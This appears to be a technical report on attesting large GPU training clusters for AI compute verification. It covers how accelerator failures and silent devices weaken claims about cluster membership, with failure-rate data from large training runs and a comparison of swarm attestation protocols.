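# Attesting large GPU clusters when accelerators fail and are replaced

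## What a cluster attestation claims, and why a silent member is a problem

Attestation is a procedure in which a computing device signs a statement about its identity and configuration, so that someone can remotely check what the device is and what software it runs. Collective attestation builds one checkable statement about a whole group of devices from the statements of its members. Companies train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, which are data-centre chips for AI work such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Accelerators break down and drop off the network so often that a statement about "the whole cluster" nearly always has members missing. Nobody appears to have published a complete protocol for collective attestation of training clusters under those conditions, though many of the parts exist in reliability engineering, attestation protocols for swarms of small devices,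 distributed-systems theory and proposals for verifying rules on AI.

### Who wants to know which chips took part

A cluster of thousands of chips is built from servers or racks joined by a network. According to NVIDIA, one server of the H100 or H200 generation holds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, which route traffic among the GPUs over NVLink, the company's own fast connection. In the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, the unit is a whole rack, for which NVIDIA lists 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a large model has too many weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a shard of them and all the chips compute every update together. In this synchronous training, one chip that stops can hold up all the rest.

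A company that runs its model on rented machines exposes its data and weights to whoever operates them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Such a customer wants proof that only genuine, locked-down GPUs will handle its data. A silent GPU, which returns no attestation report, is only a small worry for this customer. The protected mode that Asad and Grunseid describe releases the GPU's session keys only after attestation succeeds, so a silent GPU receives no data.

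Governments also care what a chip does outside the declared run. A regulator might limit the total computing power that goes into one model, and a treaty partner might want evidence that a rival state keeps to the same limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether inside known data centres or on hidden chips. Shavit calls the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. For a training cluster, the operator is the prover.

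### How one GPU attests

Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the H100's attestation procedure by instrumenting the software around it. In the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent Device Identity Key into each chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read this key. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware it has loaded (a measurement is a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint). It derives a second key, the Attestation Key, from the result, so different firmware produces a different Attestation Key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the Attestation Key.

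A verifier first collects five certificates, running from the Attestation Key through the device's identity, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the others. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

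The verifier next challenges the GPU by sending a nonce, a number it will use only once, which the GPU must include in the report it signs. An old report would carry an old nonce, so a matching nonce shows that the GPU signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference list of what a checked report establishes, has a separate entry for this match.

The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and identifies the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware. The verifier uses those versions to fetch the matching reference files from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures and compares the recorded hashes with the permitted values. If any hash does not match, the GPU fails. If everything passes, the verifier has a unique device identifier, the hardware model, the state of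 secure boot and debugging, and an overall result of true or false.

The GPU's evidence does not cover the training program. Evidence about software comes from the CPU side, where the hardware (in the Intel version that Asad and Grunseid tested) signs a measurement of the virtual machine at launch. Every link in the GPU's chain of trust also depends on NVIDIA, which installs the key, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. That may satisfy a customer but perhaps not a rival state, and Shavit notes that a verifier may have to account for collusion between the chipmaker and the prover.

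### From single reports to a statement about the cluster

Some products already combine reports on a small scale. NVIDIA returns a bundle with one overall token for the request and a separate token for each GPU or switch. Intel's service covers up to eight GPUs in one request. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a single status for a virtual machine together with its GPUs. Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to set that status to the lowest result of any component.

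If *R* is the set of devices in the request and *s(i)* is the result for device *i*, the combined status is the minimum of *s(i)* over *R*. This is a sensible rule for devices that report bad results, but it does nothing about devices that don't report, because a device outside *R* cannot lower the minimum. The list of devices that should be in *R* therefore has to come from somewhere else. For a Hopper-generation server, NVIDIA's tool counts the GPUs and switches it finds before it collects evidence, and afterwards compares the layout with the expected one. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* also includes this layout check. The expected layout is easy to specify for a server with eight GPUs and four switches, but a cluster whose membership changes from day to day has no such fixed number of devices.

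Write *D* for the declared list of members, *A* for those with a valid report, and *P* for the accelerators that in fact took part in the run. A collective statement can then make three separate claims:

1. Every device in *D* is genuine.
2. Every device in *D* runs the agreed configuration.
3. No other device took part, so *P* contains nothing outside *D*.

When every member reports, *A* equals *D* and the reports support claims 1 and 2 directly. A missing report weakens claim 1 least, provided the device has attested before. Its fused key does not change, so a month-old proof of identity is still valid as long as the records show that it is the same chip. Configuration evidence goes out of date much sooner. Gu and colleagues' threat model allows whoever controls the host to update a GPU's firmware, detach the GPU and attach it again, so claim 2 is unverified for that device from its last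 valid report onwards.

Claim 3 is harder to establish, because reports alone are not enough even when every member sends one. A thousand valid reports show that a thousand devices answered, but they are not evidence that no other device took part. The claim depends on an account of where all the other chips were, which is why Shavit's scheme includes a directory of who owns each chip. A silent member makes that account incomplete. While it is silent, it could be the undeclared extra device in another run, so its absence from one cluster weakens claim 3 for every cluster it could have joined.

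### What hardware can attest in 2026

On Hopper-generation servers, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine (one whose memory the host cannot read), so one tenant has to take the entire server. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that NVLink traffic is unencrypted for speed and is treated as trusted in the security model. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches together.

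The more recent B300 lets several tenants share a server. Each gets a partition of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and host software called Fabric Manager programs the switches to keep the partitions apart. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) finds that a tenant can verify the CPU evidence, the GPU reports, the GPUs' confidential mode, and the health and layout of the links as they appear from its own virtual machine. The tenant cannot verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go.

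This fabric-attestation gap affects claim 3 because all the GPUs in a partition can attest successfully while no signed evidence shows what else the switches connect them to. The B300 encrypts NVLink traffic, which helps protect a tenant from a prying host, but this is less help to a verifier whose prover may control both the host and the tenant. Yin and Wang think the gap could close if Fabric Manager moved into a virtual machine that can itself attest and if the routing state were signed.

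VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink fabric, and NVIDIA calls the platform the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. But encrypting a rack's connections is not the same as attesting the rack as a single system. In a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a unified system. One difficulty they named was binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution. In a relay, a genuine GPU elsewhere signs the fresh nonce, and its report is presented as if it came from the rack under examination. The nonce does not prevent this, because the signature really is fresh, but proof that the components belong together does. Kostal and colleagues' draft has an optional field for recording whether such proof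 exists.

There is less evidence about attestation beyond a single rack. Yin and Wang left the networks between servers for future work. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential training on eight B200 GPUs reduces speed by 10 to 13%, but they did not measure transfer between servers either. Shavit leaves open how a verifier could confirm after the fact which chips had been wired to which. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, comes closest to routine attestation of a whole fleet. It checks the integrity of each GPU daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and depends on a program that the operator installs. Outlook Business reports that a related check on where chips are located would be opt-in. These checks suit an operator who wants to know the state of its own machines, which is a much less adversarial setting than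 a treaty.

### Three explanations for one silence

Shavit models the prover as a covert adversary, one that may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. This model rules out open defiance, so Shavit treats a prover's refusal to go through the verification steps as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

A missing report complicates this arrangement, because it has the effect of a refusal without being one. The device may have a fault that prevents it from signing. It may be working but disconnected. A report has to pass through a driver, a host computer and a network, and the check relies on NVIDIA's revocation and reference services, so a failure at any of these points can prevent verification. Or the device may be in use elsewhere, on another host or in a job that the prover has not declared. In each case the verifier sees a deadline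 pass without a valid report. A covert adversary needs this ambiguity and can create it without forging anything.

Confidential computing hardware does not solve this problem either. It protects secrecy and integrity, but Gu and colleagues note that availability is outside its threat model, so whoever controls the host can deny service at will. A tenant renting GPUs can tolerate this, since an outage is visible and the tenant can switch providers. But a verifier faces a prover that owns the host and can silence any GPU at any time. The prover also has unlimited physical access to the chips. Shavit thinks this access is enough to undermine attestation eventually, so his scheme adds physical inspection of a random sample of chips. Baker and colleagues also expect verification through on-chip features to be open to circumvention until much more research and development is done.

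A device will almost certainly be silent if it is broken, if it is disconnected, or if it is working elsewhere for a prover that wants to hide the work. Because silence is about equally likely in all three cases, Bayes' rule implies that it barely changes the verifier's odds among them. Repeating the challenge to the same device changes little while the cause persists, so the verifier needs another kind of evidence to tell the cases apart.

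How much silent chips matter depends on the size of the training run that the rules forbid. By Shavit's figures, one H100 running at peak speed would take about 3,640 days to do the computation that trained GPT-3. If 1% of the chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s were silent, those 100 chips could do it in a little over five weeks. That is a lower bound, because real training falls short of peak speed and the chips would need working links to one another. Shavit's figure for a projected trillion-parameter model is 1.47 million chip-days, which would take the same 100 chips about 40 years.

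Shavit plans for missing hardware with an ownership directory that records chips that owners resell or damage, and he reserves an investigation for the "rare scenario" in which one prover loses a large number of chips beyond recognition. Permanent losses on that scale may well be rare, but chips in a large cluster routinely go silent for an hour or a week, and no verifier could investigate every case.

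## How often accelerators fail in large training runs

Meta has published failure counts from two very large training runs. These counts, together with data from smaller clusters, give a rough estimate of how many accelerators are missing from a training cluster at any moment.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. About 78% of the unexpected stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation handled nearly all of the unexpected stops, and only three required significant work by staff.

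Two of the paper's percentages are too low. The counts in its table add up to 419 stops, so the 148 due to faulty GPUs are 35.3% of the total, not 30.1% as printed. The same error carries over to the share for all GPU problems, which is 64% (268 of 419), not 58.7%.

The second run is more recent and about twice the size. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. The causes had changed considerably since Llama 3 (percentages here come from the counts):

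| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 2024 | 32,000-GPU run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computation) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe bus | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
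| Timeout in GPU-to-GPU communication | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption (2026 figure includes other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| All other causes | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Llama 3's rate works out at 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the newer run's rate was about 40% better. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in faulty-GPU stops to fixes for specific failures and to "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation prevents interruptions by removing suspect hardware early, so a run with fewer interruptions may have as many devices missing, or more.

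### Two failure rates for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues also give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for clusters of 100,000 GPUs, but this doesn't fit their own data from 32,000 GPUs. Their large test used 98,304 H100s (12 groups of 8,192) in 12,288 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, that many servers would have 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. One every 18 minutes is 80 a day, nearly three times as many. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't reconcile the two rates.

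The higher rate may come from an earlier Meta study, though Salpekar and colleagues do not cite it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) followed two clusters of A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, for 11 months. The first, RSC-1, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the second, RSC-2, had 2.34. At RSC-1's rate, 12,288 servers would have 80 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes, which is close enough to the higher rate to suggest that Meta calculated it this way. At RSC-2's rate, they would have one every 50 minutes, almost the same as the 32,000-GPU run.

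The right failure rate for a cluster of 100,000 H100s is unclear. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, cites a finding that the H100 runs twice as long between failures as the A100. Halving RSC-1's rate on that basis would put failures about 36 minutes apart. The rate also depends on the cluster's age. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes training language models on a brand-new cluster, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs, and a cluster of record size is usually new.

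Data on the newer B200 GPU comes from a much smaller cluster in South Korea. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s in 63 servers and records 17 fault events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. The table scales each published rate to 98,304 GPUs.

| Cluster | Events | Rate per 1,000 servers per day | Time between events at 98,304 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Job interruptions | 2.3 | 51 minutes |
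| Meta RSC-2, A100s | Failures | 2.34 | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | Unexpected job interruptions | 3.8 | 31 minutes |
| South Korean cluster, 504 B200s | Fault events | 4.9 | 24 minutes |
| Meta RSC-1, A100s | Failures | 6.50 | 18 minutes |

Lablup also cites a separate estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is what Llama 3's rate implies.

Older and smaller runs mostly had failure rates in or near the same range. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the BLOOM model's 384 GPUs had one or two failures a week, which is 3 to 6 per 1,000 servers per day. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble "almost every week" on 480 GPUs, which is a little over 2 per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's OPT model had a much higher rate of about 23, with more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992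 GPUs, but that count includes infrastructure problems and other external causes. A server in a large cluster therefore does not seem to fail much more often than one in a small cluster, and large runs stop more often mainly because they have more servers.

Reported failure rates can differ even within a single company. *TrainMover* quotes Meta as reporting 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is about 24 failures per 1,000 servers per day, more than three times RSC-1's rate. The two figures probably cover different events.

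### Interruptions, removals, repairs and losses

A verifier needs to know how many devices are out of the cluster and for how long. Interruption counts don't measure this, because a job can stop without losing any hardware. Software bugs stopped the Llama 3 run 54 times, and none of those interruptions required removing a GPU. In the 32,000-GPU run, rebooting the affected servers usually cleared Linux kernel faults.

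The failure rate also depends on what is counted. For the same 55 days on 63 servers, Lablup reports 14 cluster downtimes (4.0 per 1,000 servers per day), 17 fault events (4.9), 21 failures of individual servers (6.1) and 23 training runs that ended abnormally (6.6). All four are reasonable measures of how often the cluster failed, but none measures how many GPUs were absent.

When operators do remove hardware, they usually remove a whole server, so one faulty GPU in an eight-GPU server means removing seven working ones too. The *LLM360 K2* team kept 60 servers in training and four in reserve. After a hardware failure, it replaced the failed server with a reserve and restarted the job.

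Servers removed from a training run may still be running other jobs. The B200 cluster's main job used 60 of the 63 servers, so three were always left out. Operators kept suspect servers out of the main job by giving them small jobs of their own. For one server, gpu074, these jobs covered all of its time outside the main run. So even in an honest cluster, a verifier can't assume that a device outside the declared run is idle.

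Many removed devices come back quickly. According to Lablup's classification of the GPU fault codes that NVIDIA's driver reports, restarting the program is enough after a contained memory error, and resetting the GPU is enough after most NVLink errors. Server gpu085 failed twice on 23 October 2025, in two separate sessions, so it had returned to the main job within hours. But after one hardware replacement, the repaired servers could not rejoin the pool until someone noticed that nobody had renewed the GPU licences.

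Permanent losses are the smallest of these quantities and the hardest to estimate. Lablup describes one GPU that operators replaced after the server stopped detecting it. Over 55 days, the GPU had swapped 254 faulty memory rows for spares, and the driver never reported an error code. One replacement among 504 GPUs is too few to estimate a rate.

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei handles failures in clusters that serve models to users. Huawei grades accelerator faults on six levels, from harmless to critical, and isolates a chip completely at the top level. The paper's recovery system assumes that a failed chip may never rejoin the cluster but is still physically present, so a chip can leave the cluster permanently and remain in its rack.

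Li and colleagues also cite an IBM figure that 2 to 5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. That is 0.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 servers per day, lower than any rate in the table above, probably because it leaves out software and network problems and may count a server that fails repeatedly only once. Servers with hardware failures can often be repaired, so even this figure is not a rate of permanent loss.

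### Failures concentrate in a few servers

In the 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. If 37 independent faults had occurred at random among 4,000 servers, they would almost always have affected 36 or 37 of them.

The B200 cluster shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The driver's error codes located ten GPU failures across seven servers, with three of the failures on gpu071. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job over 73 days. The exclusions are weaker evidence because they include operators' precautions as well as real faults, and an operator who distrusts a server will keep excluding it. Kokolis and colleagues also found servers at Meta that failed repeatedly, which they called "lemon nodes".

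Because failures cluster, it is normal for the same device to be absent repeatedly, and this isn't good evidence of diversion. Clustering also means that a calculation that assumes failures are independent will understate how much the number of absent devices varies.

### Faults that raise no error

Some defective accelerators keep running but give wrong results without a crash or an error signal, a hardware error called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces its lasting forms to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these defects corrupt every calculation that uses the damaged circuit, while others cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or under certain workloads.

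Tyagi and colleagues tested how such defects affect training. They simulated faults in the H100's circuit design, recorded how each one altered the output, and reproduced those alterations in 7,664 training runs, each with at most one defect. Rare errors did little harm, but errors in certain circuits and number formats could make training diverge even at moderate rates.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption, and Tyagi and colleagues cite an estimate from Google of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures include only the events engineers caught, so the true numbers are presumably higher. Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the source took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and engineers used the position of those parameters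 to trace the fault to a server. Meta has since built a test that runs identical training several times on a single server and compares the saved results.

Attestation would not catch this kind of fault, because a chip can pass every check and still multiply incorrectly. A verifier who reran part of the training on healthy hardware might also get results that differ from an honest prover's. When the operator finally removes the chip, the operator may have no error code to support its explanation.

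Slow servers pose a similar problem. They account for four of the 21 server failures that Lablup counts. Operators had good reason to withdraw these servers from a synchronous job, but did so after noticing differences in speed between sessions, which are harder for an outsider to check than a logged hardware error.

### How many accelerators are absent at once

The average number of absent servers depends on how often servers leave and how long they stay out. If *λ* servers leave per day and each is out for *T* days on average, the expected number absent is

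*N* = *λT*.

To see why, consider a long period of *D* days. In that time *λD* servers leave, and their absences total *λDT* server-days. Dividing by *D* gives the average number of servers absent on any one day, *λT*. This is Little's law, and it holds however much repair times vary, as long as the averages are stable.

Suppose each failure removes one server. At one failure every 18 minutes, 80 servers leave per day. If they are out for three days on average, 240 servers are absent at any time. They hold 1,920 GPUs, or 2% of the 98,304 in the cluster. At the lower rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, 28 servers leave per day and about 680 GPUs (0.7%) are absent. The percentage depends only on the failure rate per server and the average time out, so it would be the same for a cluster of any size.

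Three days is an assumption, and it matters as much as the failure rate:

| Average time out | GPUs absent at 28 removals a day | GPUs absent at 80 removals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 27 |
| 1 day | 226 | 640 |
| 3 days | 678 | 1,920 |
| 14 days | 3,165 | 8,960 |

A measured average would be better, but the recovery times in Meta's two training papers and in Lablup are for jobs, not servers. A job can restart on a spare server within minutes or hours while the failed server waits days for a part. The B200 data gives some limits for individual servers. Server gpu085 was back in less than a day. Server gpu071 failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, and the lengths of the sessions in which it failed show that it was back within about 18 days each time. Server gpu119 spent roughly 1,150 hours outside the main job over 73 days, but much of that was deliberate exclusion. On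 older scientific computing clusters, mean repair time ranged from under an hour to over a day, depending on the system. Three days is therefore plausible for a cluster where many repairs need new parts, but too long for one where most servers need only a reset.

The average time out also combines short and long absences. Suppose that 90% of removed servers return after an hour and 10% return after two weeks (these shares are invented). The average time out is then 1.4 days, and at 80 removals a day about 115 servers are absent at any moment. About three of them are waiting for a quick reset and 112 are in long repairs, so nearly all the absent servers are long-term cases even though most removals are brief. This helps a verifier with limited time, because the long-term cases change slowly enough to investigate.

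The number of absent servers will also vary around its average. If failures were independent and their rate were constant, the number would usually stay within about 30 of the expected 240. Real failure rates change over time, which makes the number vary much more. Kokolis and colleagues measured rates between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days during their study. With three-day repairs, a cluster of 12,288 servers would have about 92 absent at the lower rate and about 645 at the higher.

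Rack-scale systems could raise this number further. Kokolis and colleagues expect NVIDIA's GB200, which joins the GPUs of a whole rack, to make the rack the unit of repair instead of the server. A 72-GPU rack has nine times as many GPUs as an eight-GPU server. If each of the 80 daily failures took a full rack out of service for three days, 17,280 GPUs would be absent at any time, or 18% of the cluster. This is an upper limit, because operators would presumably repair racks faster or keep them running with a part missing.

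By Shavit's figures, the 1,920 GPUs in the main example would need at least two days to repeat GPT-3's training computation and about two years to train his projected trillion-parameter model. A prover with a cluster of this size could therefore use ordinary breakdowns to hide a small forbidden run within days, but would have to keep up the same level of false absences for years to hide a very large one.

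## How swarm attestation protocols handle missing devices

Researchers first developed collective attestation for swarms, which are large groups of small networked devices such as factory sensors, household appliances and drones. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) dates the start of the field to SEDA, a 2015 protocol. The many protocols that followed make different assumptions about the network, whether devices move, and what information the verifier needs.

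Most of these devices have very little computing power. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser et al., 2015) estimates that an 8 MHz chip needs 56.9 seconds to create one digital signature but only 48 milliseconds for a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum that only holders of the same secret key can create or check. Swarm protocols therefore spread the work among the devices and usually send the verifier a summary. The amount of detail in that summary determines what the verifier learns about a device that does not respond.

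A swarm of eight devices is enough to show how the protocols differ. D1 communicates with the verifier and is connected to D2 and D3. D2 is also connected to D4 and D5, D3 to D6 and D7, and D7 to D8. Everything works except D8, which is off.

### SEDA counts the answers

In SEDA, the swarm's operator gives each device a signing key and certifies its software. Neighbours agree on shared secret keys and store the fingerprints of each other's approved software. The verifier starts a check by sending a nonce to any device, which passes a request to its neighbours. They pass it to theirs, and each device treats the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent. These parent links form a spanning tree, a branching structure that reaches each device once.

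Answers travel back up the tree. Each parent checks its children's software fingerprints and keeps two running counts, *β* for devices that passed and *τ* for devices that answered. For each child *l* it updates them as follows:

*β* ← *β* + *b(l)* + *β(l)*

*τ* ← *τ* + 1 + *τ(l)*

Here *b(l)* is 1 if the child passed and 0 if not, and *β(l)* and *τ(l)* are the counts for the devices below that child. D1 signs the final counts together with its own fingerprint. The counts leave out D1, so a swarm of *s* devices passes only if *β* = *τ* = *s* − 1.

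If a child does not respond in time, its parent sets *b(l)* and *β(l)* to 0 and *τ(l)* to −1. The −1 cancels the 1 in the second formula, so an unresponsive device adds nothing to either count. With D8 off, D1 reports *β* = 6 and *τ* = 6. Both should be 7, so the swarm fails attestation. If D8 had responded but its software had been altered, D1 would have reported *β* = 6 and *τ* = 7.

In this example, the counts distinguish a missing response from an incorrect one, but SEDA doesn't use this distinction. Asokan and colleagues consider an unresponsive device compromised because it isn't functioning correctly either way. In *Remote Attestation*, Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) find that most protocols make the same assumption, but object that this isn't always enough where uptime is critical, as in a hospital or a nuclear reactor.

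Counts also become ambiguous when a device in the middle of the tree fails. If D7 were off and D8 had no other neighbour, both counts would be 5, and the verifier could not tell whether one device was off or two.

### SANA and LISA name the missing device

SANA replaces the counts with an aggregate signature, which merges many signatures into one. According to *POSTER Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*, the verifier stores every device's public key and sends a random challenge, which again spreads along a spanning tree. Devices with approved software all sign the same message, so their signatures combine into a single short one. In BLS, a common aggregate signature scheme, the combined signature is the product of the individual ones, and the verifier checks it against the product of the signers' public keys. If D8 is off, the report must list it as an exception so that the verifier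 multiplies only the keys of D1 to D7.

Using aggregate signatures, *SANA* (Sadeghi, Schunter and colleagues, 2016) attested a simulated network of a million devices in 2.5 seconds. But *CoRA*, a 2020 protocol paper, describes an attack on aggregate signatures in which the attacker removes a device and adds a random value where its signature should be. This makes the combined signature invalid, and the verifier can't tell which device is at fault because it can't extract individual signatures. SANA's security proof is also incomplete. *One For All* (2025) analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, and found that attacks are possible unless certain undocumented assumptions hold.

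In *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (2017), Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues propose Quality of Swarm Attestation, a measure of how much a verifier learns. The lowest level is a single yes or no for the whole swarm. Higher levels give intermediate results such as a count, then a list of the devices that passed, and finally that list with a map of their connections.

The same paper presents two protocols, LISAα and LISAs. In LISAα, devices forward each other's reports to the verifier without combining them. The verifier starts with every device in a "no reply" set and moves each one to "passed" or "failed" when its report arrives. D8 stays in the "no reply" set. In LISAs, parents check their children's reports and combine them, which saves bandwidth but loses information. A device that finds its own software altered sends no valid report, so the verifier can't tell whether D8 is compromised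 or off. If the connection between D3 and D7 broke before D7 reported, the verifier would lose the results for both D7 and D8.

A LISAs device also identifies its children from their acknowledgements. If D8 is off from the start, D7 doesn't register it as a child, so it doesn't wait for it. The verifier detects the absence only because it already has a list of all eight devices.

In LISAs, the time a device waits for its children is proportional to *n* − *d*, where *n* is the size of the swarm and *d* is the device's depth in the tree, so deeper devices stop waiting sooner. If all devices waited equally long, a device that stopped responding midway could make its parent miss the deadline too, then its grandparent, and so on up to the verifier.

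### PADS allows for "unknown"

Tree protocols need connections to hold while the check runs, which is a problem for moving devices such as drones. SALAD, a protocol for networks with unreliable connections, spreads proofs from device to device so that the verifier can collect the result from any of them. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) does something similar with a method called minimum consensus.

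Each PADS device checks its own software at a scheduled time and keeps a table with two bits for every device in the network. The code 00 means compromised, 10 means healthy and 11 means unknown. At first, a device's table contains only its own result, with all other devices marked 11. The device then broadcasts its table repeatedly and, for each entry, keeps the lowest value from its own table and its neighbours' tables. In the example, D1 receives results for D2 and D3 in the first exchange and for D4 to D7 in the second. D8's entry stays at 11 however long the exchanges continue.

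A healthy device may be silent because it is idle or out of range, so Ambrosin and colleagues reject the assumption that a silent device is compromised. Their protocol, PADS, reports the device as unknown and leaves the decision to the verifier. A healthy device can also be listed as unknown because its result hasn't arrived yet. In a simulation with about 8,200 moving devices, it took a little under 70 seconds for 95% of the devices to have results for 95% of those within reach.

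The table compares what the verifier receives in the example:

| Scheme | D8 is off | D8 answers with altered software |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, with the expected total known | Fail | Fail |
| Counts (SEDA) | 6 passed, 6 answered, 7 expected | 6 passed, 7 answered, 7 expected |
| List (LISAs) | D1 to D7 passed, D8 no reply | D1 to D7 passed, D8 no reply |
| List (LISAα) | D1 to D7 passed, D8 no reply | D1 to D7 passed, D8 failed |
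| List (PADS) | D1 to D7 healthy, D8 unknown | D1 to D7 healthy, D8 compromised |

None of these results shows why D8 isn't responding or how long it has been missing. PADS also assumes a fixed number of devices and defers support for devices joining or leaving to future work.

### Measuring an absence

DARPA, an extension of SEDA, detects physical tampering by how long a device is absent. It assumes that an attacker must capture a device and disable it for a while to open it up. Devices therefore send regular signals, called heartbeats, and record the ones they receive from others. A device that misses heartbeats for longer than the shortest plausible attack comes under suspicion. The LISA paper calls this kind of absence detection the only practical defence against physical attacks, other than putting tamper-resistant hardware in every device.

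Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, take a different approach. Their devices measure themselves on a schedule, whether or not a verifier is in contact. At time *t*, a device stores the record

*M(t)* = ⟨*t*, *H(mem)*, MAC(*t*, *H(mem)*)⟩,

where *H(mem)* is a fingerprint of its memory. The verifier collects these records later. Malware on the device can delete or alter a record, but it can't forge one because it has no access to the secret key, so tampering is evident at the next collection. The device needs a clock that software can't reset. It also overwrites its oldest records when storage is full, so if it has room for *n* records and makes one every *T* hours, the verifier must collect them at least every *nT* hours.

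ERASMUS can therefore account for some absences afterward. Suppose D8 was running but disconnected for three days and measured itself every hour. When it reconnects, it can present 72 records. If it was off, it has no records for those days. An infection that comes and goes between two measurements does not appear in the records, so the paper suggests that irregular intervals may work better.

Some protocols limit how long a device can go unchecked. In *WISE* (Ammar, Washha and Crispo, 2018), the verifier checks only part of the swarm in each round, chosen by estimating which devices are most likely to be compromised. Every device has a maximum time between checks, and its history records each round as healthy, compromised or not attested. A later protocol, PASTA, deals with missing devices more directly. According to its abstract, as reproduced in CPS-VO's *Biblio*, it can cope with "arbitrary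 device outages" and is far more robust than earlier protocols.

### Listing every GPU is affordable

A verifier can challenge many GPUs at once. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, consider it infeasible to attest large cloud networks one node at a time, which is a fair objection if each check has to finish before the next begins. If each GPU in the previous section's cluster of 98,304 produced 10 kilobytes of evidence, the total would be about one gigabyte. With five certificates and one report per GPU, the verifier would have about 590,000 signatures to check. One processor core that checks 1,000 signatures a second would finish in about ten minutes, and sooner in practice because GPUs share some of the certificates. The results alone, at two bits per GPU as in PADS, would fit in 25 kilobytes.

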